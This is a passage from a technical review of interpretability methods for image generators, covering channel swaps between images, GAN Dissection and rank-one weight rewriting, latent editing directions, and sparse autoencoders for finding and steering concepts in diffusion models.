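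Correlated properties such as skin and hair colour motivated the search, but the toy generator leaves them out. Its groups are statistically independent because they have separate latent inputs, and the proof does not cover groups that share latent inputs.

It also depends on the groups' contributions adding up. All the channels in one toy group follow the same latent variable, so replacing only one of them creates a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. In the toy generator, the change still appears only at that group's pixels. In a deep network, later layers can respond unpredictably to such a combination, which matters because the procedure begins by replacing channels one at a time. A smaller mismatch is that the proof counts any influence above zero, while the experiments keep the brightest quarter of each map.

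### Hair, faces and backgrounds

The experiments began with a small VAE trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to generate 64-by-64-pixel faces. With three clusters, the templates matched the background, the face and the hair. Exchanging the face cluster gave one person the facial features of another and left the hair in place, without visible seams.

To check the choice of three clusters, Besserve and colleagues split the channel maps at random into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so that the runs shared one part. They then compared the labels that each run gave the maps in the shared part. The labels matched for more than 90 per cent of these maps with three clusters, and for considerably fewer with four. Matching templates had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Clustering with k-means, a more standard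 method, was less stable.

These figures show that the clusters depend little on which channels are included. They are not evidence that the clusters are modules, because the maps could fall into three stable regions even if swaps produced impossible states. Some maps also spread over regions that belong to different clusters.

A small GAN trained on the same photographs also gave three stable clusters, although these were the less natural groupings described earlier. Whatever separation the swaps revealed arose even though the GAN's training did not reward disentanglement.

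BEGAN, a larger face GAN that other researchers had already trained, produced sharper images. Swapping channels in a single layer had little visible effect, so Besserve and colleagues had to replace channels of the same cluster in two successive layers, the fifth and sixth. They attributed this to the network's greater depth. One cluster then clearly transferred hair from one face to another. The second covered the contours of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the third covered the eyelids and the shape of the face. The training photographs were cropped tightly, which left little room for a separate background.

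They also measured the quality of the BEGAN hybrids with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of the activations they produce in an image classifier. They scaled the distance so that it was 1 between real photographs and BEGAN's ordinary output, and used 10,000 images of each kind.

| Hybrids made by swapping | Distance to real photographs | Distance to ordinary BEGAN output |
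|---|---|---|
| Cluster 0 | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Cluster 1 | 1.143 | 0.093 |
| Cluster 2 | 1.158 | 0.097 |

The hybrids were 2 to 16 per cent further from real photographs than ordinary output was. This is good evidence that the swaps did not ruin the pictures, but weaker evidence for modules, because the measure compares whole sets of images and would also give a good score if swapping a cluster barely changed them. In the abstract of the conference version, Besserve and colleagues claim only that modularity between groups of channels "is achieved to a certain degree".

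### Koalas, teddy bears and new combinations

BigGAN generates 256-by-256-pixel images in any of the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The user supplies a category as well as random numbers, so the two runs can show different things. Swapping channels in the seventh of its twelve blocks could exchange the backgrounds of a cockerel and an ostrich while leaving the birds nearly unchanged. Swaps between a koala and a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree, and also a "teddy-koala" with the toy's texture and the animal's colour, against a plain indoor background.

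Some swaps worked less well. Besserve and colleagues measured how evenly a classifier spread its probability over the ten most likely categories. The spread was more even for a cluster whose hybrids looked poor, and for a cluster in the fifth block that mixed the body shapes of the two birds. A more even spread could serve as a rough automatic warning of a bad hybrid, though a well-drawn but unfamiliar object might also produce one.

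If BigGAN never generates a teddy bear in a tree without intervention, the picture is not a faithful counterfactual. The strict definition of a module excludes such new combinations, so it cannot explain why the picture looks right.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, worked out a case in which such combinations are sure to come out correctly. They consider a decoder that draws an image as a sum of separate pictures, each controlled by its own block of latent variables:

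$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

Suppose real images are also generated this way, and the trained decoder reconstructs the training images perfectly. Some further conditions are needed. For example, the decoder must be sufficiently nonlinear, and the latent values in the training data must form one connected region. Under these assumptions, each learned block provably corresponds to a true one. The decoder then also generates the correct image for every combination of block values that appeared separately in training.

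They tested this on images of two balls that move up and down, leaving out every image with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could still draw both balls high up, but an ordinary decoder could not. On the omitted images, the additive decoder's learned variables scored 89.5 out of 100 for how well they tracked the true heights, while the ordinary decoder's scored 73.7.

The toy generator of Besserve and colleagues is also additive, but BigGAN isn't, so the theorem does not cover the teddy bear in the tree. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that guaranteeing new combinations requires restricting the decoder's form as well as disentanglement on the training data. Their additive form can't represent one object hiding part of another, which happens in almost any photograph. Even a correctly drawn combination may make no sense in the real world.

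### Testing classifiers on hybrids

A teddy bear in a tree is a useful test image because a classifier that relies on the background is likely to answer "koala". Besserve and colleagues gave koala–teddy hybrids to four ready-made classifiers. The answers below are for three hybrids chosen at random, which they describe as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings.

| Classifier | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | Hybrid 3 |
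|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 V2 | koala | koala | koala |
| Inception V3 | koala | koala | teddy |
| NASNet-Large | koala | teddy | teddy |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | koala | teddy | koala |

They conclude from three pictures that NASNet copes best with a change of surroundings, but that is far too few to rank four classifiers. In a larger comparison, they made hybrids at different depths and recorded how often each classifier recognised one of the two original categories. Swaps near the output barely altered the picture, and all four classifiers had high recognition rates. For swaps in the fifth and sixth blocks, the classifiers differed clearly, and Inception-ResNet, not NASNet, did best. But this rate counted whichever category a classifier recognised more often, so one that relied on the trees could have scored well by consistently answering "koala".

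Calling "koala" a mistake also assumes that the swap moved only the surroundings, but the teddy-koala shows that a swap can mix the objects too. The test does show that the classifiers use different cues, but someone would have to label the hybrids independently to find out which of them is right.

### What influence maps miss

Influence maps record where a picture changes, so they work best for modules that occupy a region. If one group of channels sets the colour of the hair and another its texture, both produce a map in the shape of the hair, and the clustering will merge them. A channel that controls the lighting may change every pixel, but after thresholding its map contains only the brightest quarter (1,024 of 4,096 pixels in the small VAE), so the channel is grouped with whichever region it affects most. The stability check can't detect either error, since both would recur in every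 run.

The experimenter also sets the number of clusters by hand. Three was a well-supported choice for the small VAE, but it may not be the only sensible level of detail. For example, a cluster labeled "face" is little help to someone who wants to edit eyebrows.

Swaps are harder to interpret in deeper models. In both BEGAN and BigGAN, skip connections carry information past some of the layers, and each BigGAN block also receives the random numbers and the category directly. A single layer's channels therefore no longer determine the picture alone, and information from the first image can bypass the swap. This may partly explain why changing two successive layers worked better. It also means that a weak effect in one layer doesn't prove that its channels are unimportant.

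Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, tried a similar swap in current diffusion transformers, which are diffusion models that use a transformer to remove noise. They started two generations, a source and a target, from the same noise with different prompts. At every denoising step, they copied the channels with the largest average activations from the source run into the middle layers of the target run, usually 1,024 per layer. The target run then produced almost a copy of the source image. In FLUX.1-schnell, one of the five models they tested, its similarity to the source was 98.0 on a scale where 100 means identical, against 53.4 for the target.

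Under the formal definition, a group that contains every variable in a layer is trivially a module, and swapping it reproduces the other image. The result would pass any test of image quality, but the swap hasn't separated anything. An intact hybrid is informative only if it also keeps something recognisable from the first image.

Turri and colleagues got real mixtures when they restricted the swap to the part of the image where the source run placed its main subject. In FLUX.1-schnell, these mixtures had similarities of 71.2 to the source and 77.6 to the target. The separation here came from the choice of locations, since the same channels carried both subject and background.

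Researchers can also rank components by what they change in an image rather than where they change it. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, and used it to estimate how much each component contributes to an attribute named in words. Intervening on the top-ranked components changed that attribute in the generated images. The components' relative importance varied substantially between attributes.

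## What do single units and directions control in GANs and autoencoders?

When swapping activations transfers something from one image to another, a person still has to work out what was transferred. Researchers can instead start with a named object, such as a tree, and look for the channels that produce it. They can also look for directions, which are combinations of variables that change one aspect of an image when adjusted together. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021 and used GANs, but current methods grew out of it. Researchers now look for editing directions in diffusion models too, and they edit language models with a version of a weight update developed for GANs.

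### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generators trained on photographs of churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes. They call each channel of a layer a unit, and they begin by comparing where a unit is active with where an object appears. To look for tree units, they generate images and run a segmentation network, a separate network that marks which pixels belong to trees. They then enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and keep the locations above a threshold. The score is the intersection over union (IoU),

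$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|},$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels where the unit is active and $S$ the set of tree pixels, with both counts averaged over many images. If the unit is active on 60 pixels, the tree covers 80 and the two share 40, the IoU is 40/100, or 0.4.

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, the matches varied with depth. Almost no units in the first layer matched objects, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

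People mostly agreed with the automatic labels. Bau and colleagues asked them to describe the patches that activated each of 512 units, and for 201 units at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those units, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. The method missed some units because the segmentation network had no category for what they detected, such as white bars at the top and bottom of the picture.

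A unit can be active wherever there are trees without helping to produce them. To test for this, Bau and colleagues generated one image with a group of units set to zero and another with the same units set to their average values where trees are present. The difference in tree pixels between the two, averaged over many images and locations, is the group's average causal effect. There are too many possible groups to test them all, so they gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1, used gradient descent to make the effect large while penalising high coefficients, and kept the 20 units with the highest coefficients.

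### Trees, artefacts and doors

Removing tree units made trees shrink or vanish from the church pictures while the buildings stayed. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), found that removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 images. Details of the buildings behind the trees appeared, so the generator had apparently computed more of the scene than it normally shows.

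In conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training picture contains it. That would fit the earlier argument about modules, because training has not determined how the later layers should handle a conference room without chairs if the generator never produces one.

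They also used the method to reduce visible artefacts in generated images. By looking through strongly activating images, a person could identify 20 units associated with artefacts in about ten minutes. Removing those units lowered the Fréchet inception distance to real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units gave a distance of 43.17. Human judges found the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. They measured the distance on images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement on typical output was probably smaller.

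The door experiment tells us the most about how units work together. Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at different places in church scenes. On buildings this produced doors whose size, material and angle suited the wall, but in the sky or on a tree it produced no door. They traced the signal through the network and found that it grew until about layer 12, and that its effect on the last layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Whether these units produce a door therefore depends on the activity of other units nearby. This helps people edit images because it prevents absurd results, but it also means that the label "door unit" leaves out part of the computation.

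### Changing a rule of the generator

Zeroing a unit can only remove something from an image. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead changed the weights of one layer so that the generator would draw something new in every future image. After one such edit, a generator of church images drew trees growing out of towers.

They treat the layer as an associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of keys and values. A key $k$ is the list of activations that enters the layer at one location, and its value $v$ is the small patch of activations that the layer produces there. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, tend to have similar keys. The weights $W$ turn keys into values, so $Wk \approx v$. Suppose someone wants the key $k_*$ to produce a new value $v_*$, with as little squared error as possible on the other stored pairs. The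 solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad C = KK^{T},$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys and $\Lambda$ is the vector that makes $W_1k_* = v_*$. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

The factor $C^{-1}$ limits the side effects. Any other key $k'$ receives the fraction

$$\frac{k'^{T}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

of the change made at $k_*$. Take keys with only two entries, where the first varies far more than the second, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If $k_* = (1,1)$ and $k' = (1,0)$, the fraction is 0.01/1.01, or about 1 per cent. Without $C^{-1}$ it would be one half. The update works mainly through the entry that distinguishes $k_*$ from common keys.

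Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues keep the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and find $\Lambda$ by optimisation. A user copies a region from one generated image, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places where the change should apply. Bau and colleagues compared this method with retraining all the weights on the same examples, using 10,000 images per edit. The last column gives the perceptual distance between the original and edited images outside the target region; 0 means no change.

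| Edit | Method | Success | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domes to spires | Low-rank update | 92% of dome pixels changed | 0.02 |
| Domes to spires | Retraining all weights | 41% | 0.36 |
| Domes to trees | Low-rank update | 49% | 0.03 |
| Domes to trees | Retraining all weights | 10% | 0.31 |
| Closed lips to smiles | Low-rank update | 84% of faces smiling | 0.04 |
| Closed lips to smiles | Retraining all weights | 86% | 0.40 |

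78 per cent of the unmodified model's faces already smiled, so the smile edit is less impressive than it looks. The low-rank update's clearest advantage is that it changes little else in the picture.

The rank-one update also worked better than removing units. A generator of church images had learned to draw stock-photo watermarks, and a sample of 1,000 images contained 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing 30 text units left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left 4 but began to distort the buildings, while the rank-one update removed all the watermarks.

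In a generator of kitchen images, adding a window normally adds a reflection to a shiny table. Bau and colleagues reversed this relation with a rank-one change to one layer, so that adding windows dimmed the reflections. The experiment shows that changing this layer can reverse the relation, but not how information about the window reaches the table.

This part of the GAN work has the most direct follow-ups. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the update to image classifiers, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still uses rank-one edits to correct them. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) uses a related update to insert many facts into a language model at once, with keys that encode subjects and values that encode facts about them.

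### Directions and style channels

In StyleGAN, a family of GANs known for realistic faces, users can edit an image at several stages of its generation. A small network first turns the random input $z$ into another list of numbers, $w$. Each layer then converts $w$ into style parameters, which adjust the activations of individual channels.

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) applied principal component analysis to a million sampled values of $w$. This finds the direction along which the samples vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Adding a multiple of one of these directions to $w$ edits the image, and a person looks at the result and names the direction. BigGAN has no $w$, so they analysed the activations of an early layer instead and used regression to find matching directions in the model's random input.

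Positions along these directions were nearly independent. In the face model, any two shared at most 0.3 bits of information, while each carried about 7 to 9 bits. Some directions still mixed several concepts, as we would expect from the theorem about independent latent variables. One direction changed both head rotation and apparent gender, but gave a purer rotation when applied only to the first three layers.

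Härkönen and colleagues judged side effects mostly by eye. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. An edit that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children. Such observations can expose correlations learned from the training photographs, but they don't provide a rate of side effects to compare with other methods.

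Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, found directions without generating any samples. Their method, SeFa, uses only the generator's first step, $y = Az + b$. Moving $z$ a distance $\alpha$ along a direction $n$ adds $\alpha An$ to $y$, whatever $z$ was. They therefore look for unit-length directions that make $\|An\|^2$ as large as possible, and these satisfy

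$$A^{T}A\,n = \lambda n.$$

SeFa's directions are the eigenvectors of $A^TA$ with the largest eigenvalues, which a computer can find in under a second. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that this is roughly principal component analysis of the weights, whereas GANSpace analyses samples. For StyleGAN, SeFa takes $A$ from the weights that convert $w$ into style parameters.

To measure side effects, Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 faces along each direction and recorded how a classifier's scores changed. The direction that should have added eyeglasses raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.09, but raised gender by 0.55 and age by 0.46, the same amounts as the gender direction. They suggest that this happened because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often, and because glasses are too small a variation for a method that looks for large ones. InterFaceGAN, which learns directions from labelled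 examples, raised the eyeglasses score more, by 0.24, but also raised gender by 0.37. When users compared edits to StyleGAN faces, they preferred SeFa's to GANSpace's 59 per cent of the time.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied individual style parameters, or channels, of which a large StyleGAN2 face generator has 9,088. They scored disentanglement, meaning how far each variable captures only one attribute, at 0.31 for $z$, 0.54 for $w$ and 0.75 for the style parameters. To find a channel for grey hair, they looked for parameters that consistently differed from the average in 10 to 30 grey-haired faces. For 16 of the 26 attributes they tested, they found at least one channel that could control the attribute on its own. No single channel made a face younger, but there were separate ones for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. Faces may be a favourable case,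 since 31 per cent of the face generator's feature channels acted on one recognisable region, compared with 8 per cent in a bedroom generator.

Wu and colleagues measure side effects with a metric called attribute dependency. They edit each image until the classifier score for the target attribute has changed by a fixed amount, then measure how much the scores for other attributes have changed. This improves on simple re-scoring, which can make a weak edit look cleaner because it changes the image less. For the three attributes compared (gender, grey hair and lipstick), single channels had smaller side effects than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN. The classifiers are imperfect, and the lipstick classifier could give a man wearing lipstick a score that indicated none, so they relied on changes in scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

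### Decoding and encoding again

A VAE has an encoder, which can take the place of attribute classifiers. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, change one latent variable, decode the result into an image and encode that image again. If $h(z)$ is the result of decoding and re-encoding $z$, the response of variable $k$ to a change in variable $j$ is

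$$M_{jk} = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_k(z^{(j)}) - h_k(z)\big|^2},$$

where $z^{(j)}$ is $z$ with a fresh random value for variable $j$. When $M_{jj}$ is near 0, changing the variable has no effect that the encoder can detect. When the encoder recovers every value exactly, $M_{jj}$ is 1.

Changing one latent variable can affect another, even though both are inputs, because real images usually occupy only part of the latent space. Suppose they all lie near the line $z_1 = z_2$, and that decoding and re-encoding moves any point to the nearest point on that line. If we change (1, 1) to (−1, 1), decoding and re-encoding gives (0, 0), so the second variable has also changed, from 1 to 0.

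Leeb and colleagues studied a β-VAE trained on computer-generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes. They used labels to select changes that affected only one property at a time, and found that latent variable 20 mainly controlled the object's size. A standard disentanglement measure had credited variable 4 with encoding size, because the variable and size were correlated. Changing variable 20 affected variable 4, but not vice versa.

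Leeb and colleagues interpret the responses as a causal graph of what the model has learned. But an arrow from variable 20 to variable 4 describes the decoder and encoder together, so an encoder error could also produce one, and the method can't detect any change that the encoder ignores. They acknowledge that the method needs accurate reconstructions and works best when single variables carry meaning. They tested it on simple benchmark images.

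### Controls without explanations

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, but they differ in what else they require.

| Method | What else it needs | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| GAN Dissection | Generated images and a segmentation network | Units that add or remove a named object |
| Rewriting | Sampled activations and a few examples marked by a user | A weight change that alters every relevant image |
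| GANSpace | Many samples and a person to name the directions | Directions of greatest variation |
| SeFa | A person to name the directions | Directions with the largest effect on the first step |
| StyleSpace | Generated images, plus a segmentation network or example images | Single channels for a region or attribute |
| Latent responses | An encoder, plus labels to identify known properties | Latent variables that respond to one another |

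Most of them give control over the output without explaining how the model computes it. Tracing the door signal came closer, but Bau and colleagues did not explain how the later layers suppress it.

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so later researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) used such features to steer diffusion models.

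## How are concepts found and steered inside diffusion models?

A GAN generates an image in one pass, but a diffusion model runs the same network many times, so anyone editing its activations has to choose at which step to intervene as well as where in the network. Of two early methods from 2022, one adapted the editing directions of GANs to diffusion models, and the other linked each word of a prompt to a region of the image. Most current work uses sparse autoencoders, which produce a list of features without anyone having to name them in advance.

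### Directions in the bottleneck

The denoising network in many diffusion models is a U-Net, which shrinks its grids of activations in stages to the smallest, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges them. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited images by adding a direction to the bottleneck activations, without retraining the network.

A simple edit of this kind nearly cancels itself out. At each step, the sampling program uses the network's noise estimate $\epsilon$ twice, once to estimate the clean image and once to put back the right amount of noise for the next step:

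$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\underbrace{\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}}_{\text{clean image}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon}_{\text{noise put back}}.$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from near 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. Suppose it goes from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step, and an edit to the bottleneck raises $\epsilon$ by 1 at some pixel. The first term falls by 0.721 and the second rises by 0.693, so the pixel changes by 0.028. Kwon and colleagues used the edited estimate in the first term and the original estimate in the second, so the pixel changes by 0.721, about 25 times as much. They edited only the early steps and ran the rest normally, except that they added fresh noise near the end to improve quality.

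In Kwon and colleagues' method, a pair of prompts can define the desired change, and training then finds the direction that produces it. They reported that the edits were consistent across images and denoising steps, and that the method worked on faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. *CASL* (2026) trained the method on 100 images as a baseline, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on its editing process.

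But a direction for "smiling" captures only a concept that someone has already chosen to look for. It doesn't show what else the bottleneck encodes, or how the later layers turn the change into a smile. Many newer generators also use transformers instead of U-Nets, so they have no bottleneck to edit.

### Linking words to regions

In a text-to-image model, the prompt usually enters through cross-attention. For each location in a grid of activations, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for every word in the prompt and weights the information from each word by its score. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) turned these scores into a map for each word. They enlarged the word's score grids to the size of the image and added them up across all layers, attention heads and denoising steps. To get a definite region, they kept the pixels that reached a set fraction of the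 map's maximum.

They tested the maps on images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, marking by hand where each noun in the prompt appeared. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the maps had an average intersection over union of 64.8 per cent for 80 common kinds of object. Marking the whole image as the object scored 20.4, and the best segmentation network trained on those categories scored 84.0. Human raters judged maps for verbs and adjectives to be about as good as those for nouns, but rated maps for numerals and adverbs only fair.

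The maps also helped diagnose failures. Given a prompt such as "a giraffe and a zebra", the model often drew only one of the animals. It drew both objects for 52 per cent of prompts when they were similar and 61 per cent when they were dissimilar. The maps of similar objects overlapped about twice as much as those of dissimilar ones, and the model rarely drew both objects when the overlap was high.

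An attention map shows where the network draws on a word, but not what information it takes from that word. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while holding all the attention maps fixed. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel, and because the maps were identical, they can't explain the difference between the pictures. Adding up the maps from all the heads also hides any differences in what each head does. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) addresses this by using scores for how strongly each head responds to a given visual concept.

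### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, whereas the autoencoders in earlier sections compress an image into fewer numbers.

Let $x$ be the activations at one layer and one location in the image. The encoder computes a strength $s_i$ for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $f_i$ in proportion to those strengths:

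$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i s_i f_i.$$

Training sets $W_{\text{enc}}$, the biases $b$ and $c$, and the directions $f_i$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, subject to a rule that keeps most strengths at zero. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The L1 rule adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_i |s_i|$ to the error. The JumpReLU rule sets a strength to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature.

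A small example has two neurons and three features: fur, with direction (1, 0); red, with (0, 1); and rose, with (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both fur and roses, so it has no single meaning. The biases are zero, and the encoder multiplies $x$ by the same three directions and keeps only the largest strength.

| Activations | Strengths for fur, red, rose | Feature kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
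|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | fur, 2 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | rose, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 3, 3, 4.2 | rose, 4.2 | (2.52, 3.36) | 0.36 |

The activations (3, 4) could also be 3 units of fur plus 4 of red. The sparsity rule selects the rose because it needs only one feature. Choosing the explanation with fewer features is usually the purpose of the method, but it relies on an assumption about the network. A patch of red fur could produce the same activations, and this autoencoder would identify it as a rose.

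To name a feature, researchers look at the image regions that activate it most strongly. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) automated this with a vision-language model, which wrote a description of each feature from pictures with the active regions painted blue. To test the description, a model judged whether it fitted, one image at a time. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) avoided written descriptions because language models make mistakes about counting and position. It instead used object detection and segmentation, and gave a feature an object's label if the feature's active regions overlapped the object enough, much as in GAN Dissection.

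To steer with a feature, one adds a multiple of its direction to the activations at the chosen locations, $x' = x + \alpha f_i$. This avoids the reconstruction error that changing the strength $s_i$ and decoding again would put into the image. In the last row of the table, decoding gives (2.52, 3.36) even with no change, while adding 2 units of red directly to the activations gives (3, 5).

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, not how later layers use them. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) therefore uses transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input.

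### Transferring features between images

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs only one to four denoising steps, in *One-Step is Enough*. Of its 11 transformer blocks, they chose the four with the largest effect on the image and recorded what each added to the activations while the model generated images for 1.5 million prompts. This gave 384 million vectors per block. Their best SAEs had 5,120 features, four times the length of the vectors, with up to 160 active at each location.

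To test whether the features control the image, they ran a finer version of the channel swaps described earlier. They started two runs from the same noise, one with the prompt "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the other with "bunny" in place of "pig". A segmentation network marked the animal in each image. They ranked the features by how much larger their share of the total activation was in one animal than in the other. They then added the top features of one animal to the other's run and subtracted some of the features already there, which produced a blend of the pig and the bunny.

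Surkov and colleagues did this for 296 prompt pairs in nine categories, such as changing an object, a colour or a background. They measured how well each result matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original image. For the same amount of change, SAE features gave a better match than individual neurons in every category except deleting an object. When they tried to delete an object, it often moved to another part of the picture instead.

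They also compared the features with a method that needs no dictionary, which adds the whole activation vectors from one animal and subtracts those from the other. This method was "highly effective", and the SAE results approached it as they transferred more features at full strength. Features give finer control because one can transfer only some of them. The comparison is relevant to the dispute over whether networks need to be divided into learned features.

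The most useful blocks depended on the kind of edit. Features from the last of the four blocks were most relevant to colour, material, background and style, and features from the block before it to objects and poses. The test seldom selected features from the block before the bottleneck, perhaps because paired images from the same noise already have similar layouts, but adding these features by hand strongly affected the composition. The bottleneck block had little effect, which is surprising because bottleneck directions worked well in other U-Nets. Surkov and colleagues suggest that it encodes more abstract information.

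### Composition before style

SDXL Turbo can finish an image in one step, so studying it reveals little about how features develop over a long denoising process. Tinaz and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of the process, on the bottleneck and the nearest block on each side.

They first used the features to predict the layout of the finished image. For each location, they took the most active features, looked up the objects associated with them, and compared those objects with a word from the prompt. For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", they could predict roughly where the men, dirt and trees would appear using activations from the first step, when the model's own estimate of the final image showed nothing recognisable.

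Features could predict the layout without influencing it, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed the features. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they strengthened the apple features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. In the early stage, this put the apples in the chosen quarter. By the middle stage, the layout was fixed, but adding a style feature at every location could still change the style without moving anything. In the final stage, interventions changed only small details of texture. The boundaries between stages are approximate because the autoencoders cover only three points in the process.

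In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found a similar order across layers instead of across denoising steps. They tentatively suggest that one block sets the composition, a later one adds details, and the last fills in colour, texture and style. A one-step model may therefore do in successive layers some of what a multi-step model does in successive steps.

If a feature's effect depends on the step, an SAE might also need to know which step it is looking at. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, supplied this information to SAEs for PixArt, a diffusion transformer. Before encoding the activations, their method rescales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the step:

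$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1+\text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t.$$

They also tried training on a random sixteenth of the locations in each image, to reduce overfitting. The table gives averages over 28 layers on validation data.

| Training | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Ordinary SAE, sampled locations | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| With the denoising step | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
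| With the denoising step, sampled locations | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Knowing the step reduced the squared error by 17 to 19 per cent, but most of the improvement in cosine similarity came from sampling locations. Huang and colleagues also report that training converged much faster with the step.

Surkov and colleagues' results suggest that one dictionary can work well across steps without being given the step. Their SAEs, trained only on one-step generation, still explained most of the variance in a 20-step process with the original SDXL model, and the set of active features stabilised quickly. Step information may matter more on the text side of a model. In FLUX.1, a large diffusion transformer, Mazur and colleagues found that transcoders for text had twice the error, or needed several times as many active features, if they weren't given the step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for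 Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on the whole series of activations instead of separate steps.

### Larger models and dead features

Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, which has 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they almost never became active. The SAEs still explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the activations.

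This can happen because a few dozen directions in FLUX's activations contain most of the variance. If two directions out of a thousand contain 90 per cent of it, a dictionary that describes only those two explains that 90 per cent and misses the other 998 directions. To fix this, Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations before training so that every direction had equal variance. The share of dead features then fell below 30 per cent.

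In the automated naming test, SAE features were generally easier to describe than individual neurons, although a few neurons scored very highly. However, a feature can be easy to describe and still be of little use for a particular edit. For example, a feature accurately described as "reddish area" is little help in adding a hat. Shabalin and colleagues compared SAEs with ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary from actual activation vectors. The two methods had similar scores, but by eye the SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces, while the ITDA features represented colours, textures and regions.

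Steering worked only when the feature suited the prompt. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Similarly, the door units in GANs produced doors on buildings but not in the sky. Steering worked during the first five of seven steps, but steering at every step left visible artefacts.

### Finding a feature from a text query

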